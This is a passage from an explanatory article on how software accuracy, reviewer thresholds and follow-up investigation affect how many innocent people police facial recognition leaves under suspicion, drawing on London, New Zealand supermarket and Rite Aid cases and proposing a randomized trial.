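The number of innocent people still suspected is W × a × s, where W is the number of wrong top candidates, a is the share that reviewers accept and s is the share of those accepted that the follow-up fails to clear. Halving any factor halves the result, so each factor's importance depends on how far it can be reduced. Better ranking can lower W by at most 6%, while a threshold can lower it by 90%. W also depends on who is in the gallery. If the gallery held the culprit in 800 of the searches instead of 400, the reviewer would accept 56 innocent people instead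 of 128, with no change in software or procedure.

The share of culprits the threshold would miss is the least certain number in the table, because it depends on image quality. On the good photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold that removed nine in ten wrong results would have missed 1% or less of the people who were in the gallery. On the most degraded images that Pangelinan and colleagues tested, their ten-copy check rejected nearly all the wrong candidates but also more than half the right ones. A follow-up investigation doesn't depend on image quality in this way, because it can use other evidence, such as where someone's phone was.

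### When the remaining errors are harder

The table assumes that reviewers do equally well on every false match. In practice, the false matches that get past one safeguard are often the most likely to get past the next. The pairs that passed the strictest threshold in the study by Edakoth and colleagues were harder than those in a standard face-matching test, for which people had made the final selection. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.24 on the pairs that passed the threshold, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 on the standard test.

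The next table reruns the example with less favorable assumptions, which are also invented.

| Change | Innocent people still suspected, first assumptions | Less favorable assumption | Innocent people still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ranking | 121 | The reviewer accepts 30% of the new software's closer look-alikes | 181 |
| Second reviewer | 26 | The second reviewer accepts 60% of what the first accepted | 77 |
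| Follow-up | 13 | The follow-up clears 60% of innocent people | 51 |
| Threshold | 13 | The reviewer accepts 40% of the candidates above it | 26 |

Better software can do harm if it makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong candidates. A rise in that acceptance rate from 20% to just over 21% cancels the gain from better ranking, and at 30% more innocent people become suspects than before the upgrade. The choice between equally accurate algorithms could matter more than an upgrade. In the same study, the acceptance rates for the four algorithms ranged from about 17% to 29%. With 640 wrong candidates, the lowest rate would make suspects of 109 innocent people and the highest 186. These rates come from only a few face pairs.

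A threshold still helps, no matter how hard the remaining faces are to judge. It leaves 64 wrong candidates, so even a reviewer who accepted all of them would make half as many false matches as before.

Of the assumptions here, the follow-up rate makes the largest difference. Clearing 60% of innocent suspects instead of 90% leaves four times as many under suspicion. The lower rate comes from a less thorough investigation or from suspects with fewer records, not from a closer resemblance, so better software is less likely to weaken follow-up than any other safeguard.

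Using the threshold and the follow-up together would leave about one innocent person under the first assumptions and about 10 under the less favorable ones.

### What live cameras show

*Live facial recognition* scans the faces of people walking past a camera and compares them with a *watchlist*, a small gallery of people the police are looking for. Nearly every scan is a target-absent search, meaning the person scanned isn't on the watchlist, and the system raises an alert only when a score passes the threshold. Police publish counts of scans, false alerts and sometimes stops for live facial recognition, but not for searches of custody photographs, so these counts can partly test the example.

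London has the largest numbers. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Combined with the 12 false alerts, that rate implies about 2,100 alerts in 2025. Biometric Update covers fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, in *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and Sussex in *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The figures for Greater Manchester come from its *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026), and those for railway stations from its *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

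| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2025 | over 3 million | about 2,100 | 12 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | 470,000 | not given | 1 |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 |
| Greater Manchester | over 1 million | not given | 1 |
| Western Australia | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 |
| London railway stations, six months | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 |

The police forces supplied all these figures themselves. False alerts were rare everywhere, at fewer than nine per million faces, but the share of alerts that were wrong ranged from zero to 100%. At London's street rate, half a million scans would produce about two false alerts, so the software at the railway stations had a normal false alert rate. It produced no correct alerts, either because almost nobody on the watchlist walked past or because the system missed them. The trial cost more than £320,000, and its alerts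 led to no arrests. Similarly, an accurate system can generate mostly wrong leads in a database search when the culprit is rarely in the gallery.

The counts also give a rough measure of human review. In the year to September 2025, London's cameras wrongly flagged 10 people. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of them, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. If officers did not stop the four because they saw the mismatch, they accepted 60% of the false alerts, three times the rate in the example. With only 10 cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

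A stop also requires less certainty than a confirmed match. An unsure officer can ask the person for a name, and asking seems to have settled all six cases. A detective who gets a name from a database search has no such quick check, and an officer who goes to that person's home may be there to make an arrest.

Another reason live cameras are an easier test than crime footage is that police choose where to put the camera and which images go on the watchlist. The published totals give little information about missed matches, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

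### The Shaun Thompson stop

A false alert that ends without an arrest can still do harm. On February 23, 2024, a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest, according to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). He told the BBC that when he asked what he was wanted for, the officers replied, "that's what we're here to find out". The BBC's *'Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man'* reports that they let him go after about 30 minutes, when he showed them a photograph of his passport.

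Better software might not have prevented the alert, since brothers can look very alike, and a second reviewer would have seen the same resemblance. Proof of identity cleared him, but he had to supply it himself, under threat of arrest. An officer could have asked first for the passport photograph or another document, as the normal way to resolve an alert.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. They decided that the policy limits where police may use the cameras and whom they may look for, and they refused to admit expert reports that dealt partly with effectiveness. The policy they examined dates from September 2024, seven months after the stop. The ruling is therefore not evidence about how well officers catch false alerts, although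 the police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said it showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability" had been part of the design. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

### Supermarkets in New Zealand and pharmacies in the United States

Shops use the same technology to recognize people they have banned, and two cases had very different results. From February to September 2024, the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island tried live facial recognition in 25 New Zealand supermarkets. Two trained staff had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it. The country's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, ran an inquiry alongside the trial. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found that the trial complied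 with the Privacy Act, and Webster said it had reduced harmful behavior, especially serious violence.

The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner highlights possible benefits and concerns in Foodstuffs North Island's model*. New Zealand has only about five million people, so the total must count the same shoppers many times. The system deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute and kept roughly 2,000 for longer. If the number of alerts was similar, each store had only a few a week. Having two people review each alert takes little staff time at that volume, but a police force that gets a ranked list from every search has to review far more candidates. A strict threshold can therefore make a careful procedure practical.

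The inquiry doesn't show how much the second reviewer contributed, because no comparison group of stores used only one. Staff may also have known some banned customers by sight, an advantage police reviewers rarely have. Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, argued in a guest post for a civil liberties group that the commissioner's report revealed serious accuracy problems. B2B News' *Foodstuffs’ live facial recognition trial successful but with privacy concerns* (2025) notes that nobody had tested the software on New Zealand's population, so it could be less accurate for Māori and Pacific people.

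The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists describes how staff confronted customers over bad matches, banned some of them, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The company had used poor-quality photographs, trained its employees badly, and put the system mainly in neighborhoods where most residents were not white. Federal regulators later barred it for five years from using the technology in its stores.

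The contrast supports careful procedure but can't show that procedure alone made the difference. Rite Aid began before deep neural networks had transformed the software, and its photographs were worse. Its failures also started with decisions about which images to load and which stores to equip, before any employee looked at an alert.

### Unequal errors

Review does not automatically correct a system that makes more errors for some groups than for others. At the rates the National Physical Laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 target-absent searches for Black women would produce 99 wrong candidates, and 1,000 for white women would produce one. A reviewer who accepted 20% of the wrong candidates in each group would leave about 20 Black women and, on average, 0.2 white women under suspicion. Review would remove 80% of the wrong candidates in both groups but leave the ratio between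 the groups unchanged.

The ratio falls only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the false matches in the worse-affected group. A reviewer could do so, because software that is poor at telling certain faces apart may pair people whom a human can easily distinguish. But the reviewer could also reject a smaller share, because people tend to find faces from other ethnic groups harder to match. If the reviewer accepted 40% of the false matches of Black women and 20% of those of white women, the ratio would double.

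The Home Office says that visual checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. They probably do, but the department has not published rejection rates by ethnic group, which would show whether the checks reduce the disparity. The police inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026).

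Eight of the 10 false alerts from London's live facial recognition cameras in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the second claim is surprising. If false alerts fell on passersby at random, the chance that eight or more of 10 would involve Black people would be below 5%, the usual threshold for significance, unless about half or more of the people scanned were Black. The force may have made a different comparison.

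Even a significant result could come from the watchlist or the camera locations rather than the algorithm. A false alert needs a look-alike on the watchlist, so a watchlist with many Black men on it will produce more false alerts for Black men. Rite Aid put its cameras mainly in non-white neighborhoods. If a company puts its cameras mainly in Black neighborhoods, Black customers will suffer more false matches even when the error rate per scan is the same for everyone.

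Follow-up can also clear some people more easily than others, because someone with a salaried job, a bank card and a phone contract leaves more records to prove an alibi than someone who works for cash.

### The case for better software

Supporters of accuracy can point out that if the software never returns a false match, no one has to catch it through review, investigation or luck. In London, false alerts fell from most of all alerts to about one in 180 in five years. Error rates in some public tests have roughly halved every two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. People have not become better at comparing faces, and in several experiments they made an accurate system's results worse by overruling it.

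Software may also address unequal errors more directly than human review. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm for the national database and says police can use it at settings with no significant differences between demographic groups. If so, the algorithm would remove a disparity that reviewers might not correct.

This argument is convincing for live cameras and good photographs. It is weaker for a dim frame from a shop's video, where a threshold strict enough to exclude strangers may also exclude the culprit. It also depends on police accepting the threshold, and in 2024 British police abandoned a stricter one within weeks for a setting that returned more innocent people.

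Technology alone does not explain London's improvement either. The 2020 percentage comes from the first months of operational use, and the force has since rewritten its policy. Nobody has published how much of the fall came from the algorithm, the threshold, the watchlists or the choice of sites.

### The case for better procedure

Procedural safeguards work with existing software and images. The Federation of American Scientists considers rules for human operators much easier to introduce in the near term than a technical fix for bias. Checking where a suspect was at the time of the crime can also expose a false match, whether it came from a bad camera, a biased algorithm, a look-alike brother or a careless reviewer. In the known wrongful arrests, police usually had access to such evidence.

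In the example, officers follow up a match with an investigation, but getting them to do this is difficult. The British police inspectorate found in 2026 that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not count as evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered a Home Office survey could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

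Oversight of these checks was no better. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number, seven had no auditor, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. In London, a person reviews every live alert, but Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the data protection regulator found the force did not refresh its training on live cameras or officially record who had completed it.

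Enforcing the follow-up rule matters as much as its content. A follow-up that clears 90% of innocent people would clear only 45% if officers carried it out in half of the cases. In the example, 70 innocent people would then remain under suspicion instead of 13.

### The case that neither is enough

A small error rate can still affect many people when the number of searches is large. British police now make more than 300,000 searches of stored images a year. If every 1,000 searches left 13 innocent people under suspicion, as in the best single-change rows of the first table, the total would be nearly 4,000 people a year. Changing both the threshold and the follow-up would still leave about 400. The real British figures could be much lower or higher, but the number of errors grows with the number of searches, and the inspectorate has previously urged police to search more.

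Big Brother Watch argues that searches of stored images may be acceptable if Parliament restricts them by law, as it does DNA and fingerprints. But it objects to the current algorithm, its settings and the millions of custody photographs that it says police hold unlawfully. The group cites the British cases of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London who ended up in court.

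Some harms also remain when every match is correct. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people London's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. At a carnival in Manchester in August 2026, police reported 34 alerts, no misidentifications and 11 arrests. Many of the other alerts were for registered sex offenders, and officers checked whether they were complying with their conditions. Supporters see these checks as a benefit and critics see them as surveillance, a disagreement that can't be settled by measuring the error rate.

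This argument is right that accuracy and review cannot settle how often police should search. They still matter, though, because a legal limit on searches reduces true matches along with false ones. It would be better to limit searches to cases where the culprit is likely to be in the gallery, because this would mostly remove searches that cannot find the culprit. The British government has announced a similar law for live facial recognition cameras, which police could use only where they believe wanted people may be present. According to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, a new watchdog could stop forces that break the rules, and independent testers would have to check the software for bias.

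### Why nobody has separated the effects

Police rarely change one thing at a time, and they seldom record the results when they do. The 2024 threshold change was close to a natural experiment because the software, reviewers and gallery stayed the same while the threshold rose and then fell. Both false and successful matches declined at the higher threshold. But the inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well their searches worked, so no one can say how many innocent people the higher threshold spared or how many culprits it missed.

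Edakoth and colleagues point out that the main international standards for biometric testing measure algorithms without the people who review their output. The guidelines for reviewers also treat the review as separate from the algorithm. A buyer can therefore find an error rate for the software and sometimes one for the staff, but not one for the two together.

Wrongful arrests are also too rare to be the main measure in a trial. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, a trial would need about 940,000 searches, roughly three years of all British searches, to have an 80% chance of showing that a new procedure halved the rate.

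### A trial that would separate them

A better trial would use disguised searches with filmed volunteers, like those described earlier, and count the false matches that reviewers accept. It would film volunteers from several demographic groups with realistic cameras. Some volunteers would be in the gallery, so the trial could also count missed matches. A computer would randomly assign each probe to one of four arrangements.

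| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, the second blind |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, no threshold | Current practice in many searches | Effect of procedure alone |
| Threshold | Effect of the software setting alone | Both together |

The bottom right cell replaces the guess in the example with a measurement. If the second reviewer catches 80% of the first one's errors without a threshold but only 40% with one, the errors that get past the threshold are more likely to mislead both reviewers. Adding a second algorithm to the design would show whether an upgrade makes the reviewers' task harder.

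A national system could manage a test of this size. Distinguishing a 20% acceptance rate from 12% takes about 325 target-absent probes in each of the top two cells. False matches would be rarer with a threshold, so the bottom cells would need more probes, about 1,900 each if reviewers accepted a wrong candidate in 4% of searches with one reviewer and 2.4% with two. The total is about 4,500 disguised searches, or one for every 67 real searches in a year. The test would also need probes of people who are in the gallery.

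Follow-up needs a separate test, because no detective should investigate a volunteer for an invented crime. This test would randomize police units rather than individual searches, since detectives who learn a checklist for one case will probably use it in the next. Half the units would keep their current rules, and the other half would have to record an independent check before any arrest or lineup. Months later, a panel that did not know which rules each unit had followed would judge from all the evidence whether each lead had been right.

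Britain could measure the effects of software and training separately. The inspectorate wants a national facial recognition system, with mandatory training, in place by December 2027. If forces adopted the software and began the training on separately randomized schedules, comparing the forces would show how much each change had contributed. They would have to start recording rejected candidates and the outcomes of leads before the first force switched.
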